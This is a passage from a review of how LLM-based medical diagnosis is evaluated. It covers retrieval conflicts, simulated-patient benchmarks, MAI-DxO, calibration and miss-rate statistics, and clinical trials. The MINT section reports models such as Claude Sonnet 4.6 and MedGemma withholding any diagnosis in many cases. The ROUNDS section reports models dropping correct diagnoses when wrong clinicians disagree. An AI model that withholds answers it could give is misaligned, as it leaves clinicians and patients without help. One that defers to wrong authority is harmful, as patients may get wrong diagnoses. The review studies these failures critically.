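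For the genuine conflicts, reviewers chose the conclusion with the strongest support, for instance by preferring a randomised trial to preliminary work. Even when the prompt identified the kind of conflict and explained how to handle it, the models matched the reviewers' conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time. An automated analysis attributed 69% of the failures to answers that didn't commit to a main conclusion. Such answers fail under the benchmark's rules, but a clinician might prefer an answer that describes the disagreement to one that hides it. Many of the questions were about biology, such as how a compound affects a gene, so the scores are weak evidence of diagnostic accuracy.

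Scores can drop with contradictory passages for reasons other than the contradictions. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five models about medicines and compared the wording of their answers with official leaflets. They report that contradictory abstracts lowered word overlap by 18.2% on average, but their published scores give an average drop of about 12%. Overlap also fell by about 9% when they chose the least contradictory abstracts instead of the most relevant ones, so most of the drop may come from using less relevant text.

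### False claims and retracted studies

Some retrieved passages are wrong. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one invented clinical claim to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the answer that the claim supported in 63% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 43% and GPT-5.4 in 21%. The claims appeared directly after the question, so a false sentence inside a long retrieved passage might have less influence. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), which introduced the questions, leaves tests with retrieval to future work.

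Models are also poor at recognising retracted studies. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Each model stated in more than 80% of cases that the article had not been retracted. The software that builds the index should therefore check regularly for retractions instead of relying on the model to identify them.

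Careful selection of the texts can avoid many of these problems. Vollmer and colleagues repeated their guideline retrieval test with a second German guideline, on jaw damage caused by certain bone medicines. On 20 questions, retrieval reduced the share of answers with false content from 40% to 4%, according to a model grader. As in the first test, the questions came from the guideline itself. A diagnostic system has to cover far more diseases than one guideline does, and someone has to keep each added source current.

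## Testing the conversation with simulated patients

A written case gives every system the same findings, but in a conversation the findings depend on what the system asks. Developers therefore also have to test whether it asks good questions and waits long enough before diagnosing. Real patients can't repeat the same consultation afresh with every version of a system, and an untested system could harm them, so developers use simulated patients, which are language models that answer questions from a written case.

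### How a test is built

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,387 cases from medical exams and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, has the usual parts:

1. GPT-4o sorts each case into a hidden record with 24 fields, and resident physicians correct it.
2. A second model, DeepSeek-Chat, plays the patient. It receives the record without the diagnosis.
3. The patient follows fixed rules. It answers from the record, replies that it doesn't know if the information is missing, and denies any symptom that the record doesn't mention.
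4. The model under test sees a short note from the patient's chart and asks questions. It must diagnose within 20 turns but may do so earlier.
5. A model grader, GPT-4o again, decides whether the diagnosis matches the correct one.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to report examination and test results, so the simulated patient never recites laboratory values. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) prepares the patient's statements in advance. A model trained on messages that people sent to ChatGPT describes each symptom in everyday language, and another model picks a suitable statement during the conversation. Every system is therefore tested with the same stock of statements, which the evaluator can check beforehand. However, the stock may have no good answer to an unexpected question.

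### Choices that change the score

Test results depend heavily on how open the patient is. The same system could look excellent with a forthcoming patient, like the man with the insulinoma, and poor with the vague patients that Won and colleagues simulated.

Rules for missing information can also mislead the system. Suppose the record of a woman with Addison's disease doesn't mention salty food. Under the third rule above, the simulated patient will deny craving salt, although many people with the disease do crave it. That answer gives the system false evidence against the correct diagnosis, so "I don't know" would be a safer reply.

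The score can also depend on which model plays the patient. In AgentClinic, GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of patients correctly when it also played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did and 46% when Mixtral did. Mohamed and colleagues found that scores differed by at most two points across three patient models, perhaps because their rules leave less room for improvisation.

The turn limit had a larger effect. When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the limit from 20 interactions to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%. Raising it from 20 to 30 also lowered accuracy, but only slightly. Test orders count towards the limit, so a limit of 10 leaves few interactions for questions.

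Many benchmarks use public exam questions or published cases, which a model may have seen in training along with the answers. A conversation breaks up the original wording and may make a memorised answer harder to recall. If so, comparing accuracy on the full case and in the conversation would exaggerate how much the conversation itself lowers accuracy. Unpublished cases and cases newer than the model avoid this problem.

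Models diagnose much more accurately when they can choose from answer options. *ROUNDS* tested seven models on 1,035 cases after showing them all the findings. Average accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. Patients don't supply options, so the second figure is more relevant to a conversational system.

When the system has no answer options to choose from, the evaluator has to decide which names count as correct. Matching diagnosis codes is consistent but can be too strict. Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, has one code when it occurs with a related muscle condition and another when it doesn't. A system that chose the wrong code would be marked wrong despite naming the right disease. A looser rule might accept "vasculitis", which covers many diseases that need different treatment. The evaluator should settle such cases before seeing any results.

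Model graders handle synonyms better than simple matching, but they make mistakes. On 200 dialogues, GPT-4o's grades in MedRoundsQA agreed with the majority vote of three resident physicians about 88–90% of the time. If a grader marked 11% of correct diagnoses as wrong and 11% of incorrect ones as right, a system with a true accuracy of 30% would score 0.30 × 0.89 + 0.70 × 0.11, or 34%, and one with a true accuracy of 70% would score 66%. The measured difference between them would be about 31 points instead of 40.

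ROUNDS used GPT-5-mini to grade answers that simpler matching couldn't resolve. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of the model's decisions and confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, though it rarely missed a valid one. The accuracy reported without answer options may therefore be somewhat too high.

### Answering before the evidence is in

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied premature commitment separately from the choice of questions. Their benchmark, MINT, takes the 1,035 cases that ROUNDS later reused, splits each into pieces, such as the patient's history or laboratory results, and reveals one piece per turn. The model doesn't ask for anything, and there is no retrieval.

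In the "question first" version, the model receives the diagnostic question and answer options at the start, with an instruction to wait until it has enough information. It can answer at any turn and revise its answer later. In the "question last" version, the same information arrives in the same order, but the question comes only at the end.

When the question came first, the 11 models gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns. The table shows results for the 600 MedQA cases. The first-answer and final-answer columns count only cases that the model answered.

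| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question first: never answered | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3% | 36.2% | 29.8% | 27.2% | 50.2% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3% | 73.1% | 76.4% | 50.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 0.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
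| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 91.2% |

Answering early did little harm to GPT-5-mini's final accuracy, because the test kept supplying findings and let the model revise its answer. In a real consultation, a diagnosis may end the questioning, so the accuracy of the first answer is closer to what a patient would get. But the final answers of Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, were about 11 points less accurate than when the question came last, which suggests that it kept some of its early guesses.

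Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most accurate first answers, but it gave no answer in about a fifth of the cases, even after seeing all the findings. MedGemma-27B left half of the cases unanswered. Telling a model to wait can evidently make it too cautious, and a developer who measures accuracy only on the cases the model answers would miss this.

Models changed wrong answers to right ones up to 10.6 times as often as the reverse. Some of this is expected, since later findings usually point towards the correct disease. But Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model in the table, became less accurate as it received more findings, so developers can't assume a model will correct itself.

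Laboratory results often led the models to answer early despite the instruction to wait, and showing the results early lowered accuracy by up to 23.3%. A clinic can't withhold results that are already in a patient's file, but a developer could delay the diagnostic question by using one prompt to gather findings without mentioning a diagnosis, then a second to ask for the diagnosis. The question-last results support this design, although MINT's models didn't have to decide what to ask.

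### From a full record to a consultation

MedRoundsQA tests how well models choose their questions. Mohamed and colleagues gave 15 models each patient's complete record, then had them diagnose the same patients through conversation. None of the models used retrieval. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower in conversation.

| Model | Full record | Consultation | Record fields uncovered | Average turns |
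|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 10.2% | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 25.7% | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 30.0% | 18.3 |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6% | 35.9% | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 24.0% | 11.3 |

Phi-4's accuracy dropped the least, but only because it was so low with the full record. Kimi-K2.5 did best in conversation, diagnosing 42% of patients correctly although it uncovered 14% of the fields in their records.

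Claude Sonnet 4.5 uncovered three times as much of the record as GPT-4o but was less accurate. This seems to conflict with Braitsch and colleagues' finding that models which obtained more of the available data were usually more accurate. Counting the fields a model uncovers may be too crude a measure, because a patient's occupation can count as much as a decisive symptom. Relevance doesn't separate good questioning from bad either, because at least 90% of most models' questions were relevant to the case, and a relevant question can still fail to distinguish between the most likely diseases.

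Diagnostic accuracy typically levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, even though the questions kept getting more relevant. Depending on the model, 45% to 100% of conversations also ended before the 20-turn limit, so raising the limit would probably help little. Better questions might help more, and retrieved descriptions of similar diseases could suggest some, but this experiment didn't test that.

Mohamed and colleagues also gave the same patients different personas, varying their education, emotional tone, command of the language and occupation but not the clinical facts. Accuracy differed by about 7 to 8 points between the lowest and highest levels of education. This difference came from how the patients communicated, and an average over all patients would not show it.

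### When someone suggests a diagnosis

Patients often arrive with someone else's opinion. ROUNDS tests how models respond to this. It first asks the model for a diagnosis, then presents an incorrect one as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training. The model may keep its diagnosis, change it or decline to answer. This opinion adds no new clinical findings, and the models don't use retrieval.

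All seven models were 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points less accurate after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbours'. The four medical models were especially susceptible to the advice. On the MedQA cases, Med42-70B was right 55.2% of the time after the neighbours' advice and 17.5% after the clinicians', compared with 70.5% and 56.0% for GPT-5-mini.

The two prompts also differed in wording. In a control that changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 71.8% with lay advice and 64.9% with clinicians' advice. That gap is about half as large as in the main test, so the stated source matters, but other differences in wording probably contributed.

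Giving weight to a clinician's opinion is reasonable because clinicians are often right, but the clinicians in this test were always wrong, so any deference counted against a model. A fairer part of ROUNDS describes a panel of five clinicians, one to four of whom support the correct diagnosis. Accuracy rose with the number of supporters, even when the majority view did not change. This suggests the models were responding to how much support each diagnosis had, which is sensible, but they could also abandon a correct diagnosis without any clinical reason.

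This matters for a system that reads referral letters, which often name a suspected disease. The named disease could influence the model directly and also enter the search query. ROUNDS didn't test these two effects together.

### What accuracy leaves out

Two systems can miss the same diagnosis for different reasons, and some misses are more dangerous than others. Chouayfati and colleagues designed MTDiag to measure these differences. It draws on 1.3 million synthetic cases, the records of about 68,000 emergency patients and 415 published case reports. It tests the conversation without retrieval.

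The main example is a patient with giant cell arteritis who first mentions a three-week headache. One system asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision, and reaches the correct diagnosis. Another asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, then diagnoses a tension headache.

MTDiag links symptoms to standard medical codes, so software can work out which diseases a question helps to investigate. Software can then detect anchoring, in which a system asks only about its first guess. For example, the second system's questions all relate to migraine or tension headache, and none covers the distinctive signs of giant cell arteritis. Checking only the final diagnosis can miss anchoring when the first guess happens to be right.

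The benchmark also grades the harm from a wrong diagnosis. The tension headache diagnosis counts as a delay in care, because untreated giant cell arteritis can cause permanent blindness. A third measure checks whether a wrong answer matches one of the patient's secondary diagnoses, which would make it incomplete rather than baseless.

Chouayfati and colleagues removed emergency patients who had arrived by ambulance, rated their pain above 8 out of 10 or needed immediate life-saving care. They reasoned that such people wouldn't realistically be typing to a chatbot. But some might, and good results on MTDiag wouldn't show that a system recognises the most urgent emergencies.

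### Searching during a simulated consultation

AgentClinic is the only one of these benchmarks to test retrieval during the conversation. Schmidgall and colleagues gave models six aids, including textbook and web searches that the models could use when they chose. GPT-4 benefited most from web search, reaching 43.9%. GPT-3.5 did worse with every aid, and worst with textbook search, where the paper reports a drop of 27.1%.

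These figures need some caution because the models are all old now and the paper also gives 42.2%, with a different aid, as GPT-4's highest accuracy, which contradicts the result for web search. But the pattern fits the tests on written cases, in which retrieval helped some models and harmed others.

Another aid was a notebook that the model could edit and carry from one patient to the next. It raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy by up to 92% in relative terms. A notebook can make comparisons of retrieval methods unfair, because performance on a later case depends on the cases before it. Evaluators who aren't studying this kind of learning should clear all notes between patients.

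### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, has produced some of the strongest results in simulated diagnosis. *Science* published a study describing it on 22 October 2026, according to the Reuters article *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the main test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or physician starts with a short summary and requests further details from a "gatekeeper", a model that reveals a finding only when explicitly asked for it. The score covers both accuracy and the cost of visits and tests.

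MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 describes their roles in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another selects up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work.

In one case, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 by itself focused on nerve disease, ordered several tests and gave a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's gastric bypass and lack of fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy. GPT-5 almost certainly had scurvy's symptoms stored in its parameters but failed because it pursued the wrong findings, so searching for more text on nerve disease wouldn't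 have helped.

MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of cases, more typical of emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper version of the system scored 81% on the journal cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

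Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes an earlier round of testing that compared MAI-DxO with 21 practising physicians from the United States and the United Kingdom, all generalists working alone. MAI-DxO beat the generalists at this task, which is impressive. However, hospitals usually refer cases this difficult to specialists or teams, and the study didn't compare MAI-DxO with them.

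They also don't measure retrieval, because none of MAI-DxO's five roles involves searching medical texts. The physicians' accuracy was 14 points higher with references, which is the closest available comparison. MAI-DxO may gain less from references, as strong models often did in the tests on written cases.

Much of the improvement came from better base models, as IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), and the panel added to it. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a developer who copied the panel with a weaker model should expect lower accuracy.

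The gatekeeper makes the task easier because it answers requests precisely and can supply examination and test results, whereas a patient may be vague and can't report a scan that nobody has done. This may help explain why MAI-DxO reached 80% on emergency cases while the best model tested by Won and colleagues reached 26.7%. Their simulated patients also came from emergency department records but could only talk. The models and case selection also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of vagueness alone.

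### A test plan for retrieval over dialogue

A final accuracy score doesn't show whether searching after each answer helped. For that, the evaluator has to record what happened in every round. The following plan combines the useful parts of these tests:

1. Choose cases that the model is unlikely to have seen, and note which diseases are missing from the knowledge base.
2. Ask a clinician to list, for each case, the findings that should be known before anyone makes the diagnosis.
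3. Run each conversation with and without retrieval, using the same patient model, rules and turn limit.
4. After every reply from the patient, record the rank of the correct disease in the search results and the system's leading diagnosis.
5. Record the round in which the system commits to a diagnosis, and which of the listed findings it had obtained by then.
6. Repeat the test with patients who have the same illness but speak differently.

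Step 4 can interfere with the conversation. MINT suggests that asking for a diagnosis early can anchor some models to a poor guess. To avoid this, the evaluator can copy the conversation after each round, ask for the diagnosis in the copy and continue with the original.

The evaluator can also ask the same model for a diagnosis based on the conversation so far, without the retrieved passages. Both versions then have the same findings, so any difference in their diagnoses must come from the passages or from chance. The table shows an invented log for the tired, dizzy woman with Addison's disease, in a system that retrieves five entries per search.

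| Round | New information | Rank of Addison's entry | Diagnosis with passages | Diagnosis from the same findings without passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tired and dizzy | 38 | Underactive thyroid | Anaemia |
| 2 | Lost six kilos | 9 | Diabetes | Diabetes |
| 3 | Darker skin | 2 | Addison's disease | Haemochromatosis |
| 4 | Craves salty food | 1 | Addison's disease | Addison's disease |

Here, retrieval produced the correct diagnosis one round earlier. Both versions were right by round 4, so a test that scored only the end of the conversation would have shown no benefit. If the system had committed to a diagnosis in round 2, it would have been wrong and would have missed the most useful answer, which came next.

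The log also helps locate faults. If the correct entry doesn't move up the ranking as the patient reveals more, the problem is probably in the query or the index. If the entry reaches the top five but the diagnosis doesn't change, the model may not be using the passage. If the right diagnosis is at the top of the list but the system keeps asking about minor details, the stopping rule needs adjusting.

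The evaluator should measure when the system commits to a diagnosis separately from its accuracy, because a lucky guess can look like good judgment. For example, the system might correctly name Addison's disease in round 1 without any findings that distinguish it from dozens of other diseases. The evaluator should report how often the system commits without the listed findings, whether or not it is right. The report should also include cases in which the system had everything it needed but never gave a diagnosis.

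Comparing the leading diagnosis after the first and last rounds shows whether the later rounds fix more errors than they cause. Suppose 30 of 100 diagnoses are right after the first round. If 35 of the wrong ones become right by the end and 10 of the right ones become wrong, final accuracy is 55%. Someone should read the 10 conversations in which a right diagnosis became wrong. If the model stayed right when given the same findings without retrieved passages, a passage probably caused the error. If it went wrong both with and without passages, the patient's reply may have misled it, or the simulated patient may have broken its own rules.

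For step 6, the evaluator could simulate a patient who speaks precisely, one who is vague, one with little formal education and one speaking a second language. A fifth could mention that a doctor suspects a disease the patient doesn't have. If retrieval helps only with the precise speaker, the queries probably depend on medical vocabulary that many patients don't use. The evaluator should report results for each type of patient separately.

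Testing a hundred cases with five kinds of patient, two versions of the system and three repeats takes 3,000 conversations. The repeats are useful because the same model can ask different questions each time, but the statistical analysis must not treat three conversations about one case as three independent cases. A developer with a small budget could run every case with the vague patient and only a sample of cases with the others.

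Clinicians should check a random sample of the conversations for invented symptoms, false denials and information that the patient volunteered too readily. They should also review some diagnoses that the grader accepted and some that it rejected, without seeing its decisions or knowing which version used retrieval.

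## Evidence of safety before and during clinical use

Good results with simulated patients can justify testing a system in a clinic, but they don't show that it is safe there. Accuracy scores count every wrong diagnosis equally, however dangerous it is, and don't measure what people do with the diagnosis.

Researchers often measure little besides task performance. In their review of medical agents, Fan and colleagues found that researchers paid less consistent attention to safety, uncertainty and the traceability of evidence than to performance.

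### Errors that are hard to see

Clinicians can miss an omission more easily than a false statement, because an omission gives them nothing to check. Suppose a system suggests anaemia, an underactive thyroid and depression for the tired, dizzy woman with Addison's disease, and explains each one clearly. The clinician will notice that Addison's disease is missing only if they think of it independently. Kim, Sohn and colleagues warn that an answer can read well and still leave out a diagnosis that nobody should miss.

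Citations don't solve this problem, because they can only support what the answer includes. In the same researchers' audit, fewer than half of the cited passages were relevant, so citations can also make an answer look better supported than it is.

Some people judge an answer by its tone. When Bean and colleagues asked members of the public to explain their decisions after using a chatbot, one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

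### Outcomes to measure

An evaluation of safety needs several measures besides accuracy:

| Outcome | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Missed urgent diagnoses | Among patients with an urgent illness, the share for whom the system doesn't list it |
| Unsafe reassurance | Among patients who need urgent care, the share whom the system advises to wait or stay at home |
| Needless tests | The number of tests per patient that could not have changed the diagnosis or treatment |
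| Calibration | How closely the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy |
| Deferral | The share of cases that the system passes to a clinician, and the error rate in the rest |
| Differences between groups | All of the above, separately by age, sex, language and other relevant characteristics |

A system can send a patient to hospital for the wrong reason, which misses the diagnosis but avoids unsafe reassurance. It can also name the right disease and still advise rest. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

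Needless tests cause harm partly through false alarms. If a system orders a test with a 5% false-positive rate for 1,000 people, only one of whom has the disease, about 50 healthy people will get a worrying result.

One common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator groups diagnoses by stated confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

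where n_b is the number of diagnoses in group b and N is the total. Suppose a system gives 60 diagnoses with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first group is 75%, a gap of 15 points, and there is no gap in the second. The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

The average obscures the overconfident diagnoses, which are the more dangerous part of the result. If the clinic had set the system to defer whenever its confidence was below 80%, the system would still have given all 60 of these diagnoses, and a quarter of them would have been wrong. Repeated searches could also raise the system's confidence in a wrong early guess, so the evaluator should measure calibration after every search round.

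Evaluators need two figures to judge deferral, because a system that defers every case never makes a wrong diagnosis but is useless. They should also check how long urgent patients wait after a deferral.

Differences between groups are easy to miss because many studies describe their patients poorly. When Miao and colleagues scored the retrieval studies in their review against a reporting checklist, adherence was 87% for the items on model design but under 7% for those on patient demographics. Many of the studies were early prototypes that used no real patient data.

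### What a small number of cases can show

Serious misses are uncommon, so a test can easily be too small to measure them. In the blinded dermatology review by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of 40 cases, or 15%, whether it used no retrieval, conventional retrieval or the improved pipeline. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

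[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.15 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 7% to 29%. The three versions could therefore differ considerably in safety even though their results were the same.

The 15% is also a share of all 40 cases, including those without an urgent diagnosis. If 12 of the patients had an urgent diagnosis, for example, the model missed 6 of them, or half.

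A test that finds no misses only puts an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for r of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 cases with no misses, the miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

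Most patients in an ordinary clinic don't have an urgent illness, which weakens the evidence further. If only 6 of the 300 patients had one, the system had six chances to miss an urgent illness, and the upper limit for its miss rate among urgent patients is 39%. A better test would use 300 past patients with urgent illnesses. It would also need patients with minor illnesses, since a system could otherwise pass by calling everything urgent.

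*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of an early version of the AI tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Reviewers assessed 99 responses and found none unsafe. For a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts from a newer version. They judged 11 unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. This doesn't necessarily mean the tool had become worse, because if 1.1% of responses are unsafe, an audit of 99 has about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

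### Stages of testing

Developers usually need several kinds of evidence about safety, starting with tests that can't affect a patient's care.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | The system diagnoses patients whose illness is already known | Accuracy on real cases, including rare urgent ones | How clinicians or patients would respond |
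| Silent running | The system processes current patients, but the staff treating them don't see its output | Whether it works with live data, and how often it disagrees with usual care | Whether it changes decisions for the better |
| Supervised use | People use the system while a clinician watches and can step in | Practical problems and common errors | Rare harms, or safety without the supervisor |
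| Randomized trial | Chance decides who uses the system | Its effect on care and on common outcomes | Rare harms, unless the trial is enormous |
| Monitoring after release | Staff track errors and outcomes in routine use | Rare harms and changes over time | What caused a change, unless there is a comparison group |

The first two stages work less well for systems that talk to patients. A past record contains only the answers to questions that a clinician asked. During silent running, the system could listen to a consultation and search after each of the patient's answers, which would test its retrieval but not its questions. A conversational system therefore first questions real patients during supervised use, so the earlier tests with simulated patients matter more.

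### Physicians who use a language model

Good advice from a model doesn't necessarily improve a physician's decisions. In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases using their usual references, with or without GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 2 points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

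The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations. In another trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

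Structuring how clinicians work with the model may help. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and a customised GPT model each assessed the case independently. The model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% accuracy when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%, although this was not significantly higher.

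The way a system presents its diagnosis can also affect doctors' accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomized experiment with radiologists that covered 2,020 assessments. A step-by-step explanation improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with no model, and by 9.7% compared with a differential diagnosis. Many retrieval systems produce a ranked list of diseases, which may not be the most useful format. But a detailed explanation could make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive, so developers should test both formats on cases the system gets wrong.

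The descriptions of these four studies don't mention a retrieval system. The studies show how clinicians respond to a model's advice, and a system with retrieval would probably face similar problems. Retrieved passages might help a physician decide when to change their mind, but they also take time to read.

### Members of the public

Bean and colleagues' study in *Nature Medicine* is one of the few randomized experiments with real users that included retrieval. The researchers assigned 1,298 people in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group whose members could use any source they normally would at home. Command R+ searched the web before answering. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

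The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. They also tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

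Retrieval didn't obviously help. Command R+, which used retrieval, mentioned a relevant condition in 73% of its conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4o and 67% for Llama 3, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The models differed in many other ways, and the gap may be due to chance. Finding the right information is of little use, though, if the user doesn't recognise it among the other suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third of them were correct.

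The researchers repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on simulated patients to predict how the public will use a system. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may communicate better, but that would also need testing with people.

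### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, with 100 adults who had booked an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the visit. A physician watched by screen sharing and could stop the conversation if there was a risk of harm.

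The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 conversations, but they spoke up in three cases: to rule out a possible emergency, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still in the future. By the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%.

The patients were also at lower risk than the general public. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Participants had to speak English and use a computer instead of a phone, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients.

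AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment, and its first choice was correct for 55. The final diagnoses came from patients' charts eight weeks later. AMIE may have influenced some of them, because clinicians received its conversation and suggested diagnoses before the appointment. This possible influence matters most for the 52 patients who had no test confirming their diagnosis, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in that group.

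Physicians who reviewed the diagnoses and plans without knowing their source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could use AMIE's suggestions, so the similar ratings for diagnosis don't show that AMIE can match a clinician working alone.

Halfway through the study, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected only a slight loss of quality. However, each model handled only about half of the conversations, and with no safety stops in 50 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as nearly 6%.

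AMIE kept an updated summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis and a list of missing information, and used them to choose its questions. Brodeur and colleagues don't describe any search of medical texts, so the study is evidence about multiple rounds of dialogue but not about retrieval.

### Penda Health's studies in Kenya

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reviews what a clinician enters into the medical record and shows a green, yellow or red signal. After a red signal, the clinician must read the warning before continuing. The tool uses GPT-4o with a fixed summary of guidelines in its prompt, and neither study describes a search for passages.

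Korom and colleagues, who worked at Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

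Agweyu and colleagues then ran a larger test of patient outcomes, randomizing 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and enrolling 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included missed diagnoses, emergency care and unresolved symptoms that led to another visit. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the tool may have had no effect. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. The adjusted result favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. This may be because patients were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic supplying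 23% of the tool group but 9% of the control group.

The trial was far too small to compare deaths and hospital admissions, which affected 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. If a tool reduced such events from 0.35% to 0.25% of patients, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if patients of the same clinician have similar outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues also estimate that a trial would need over 100,000 patients. This trial also provides little evidence about older people, because only 136 patients were over 55.

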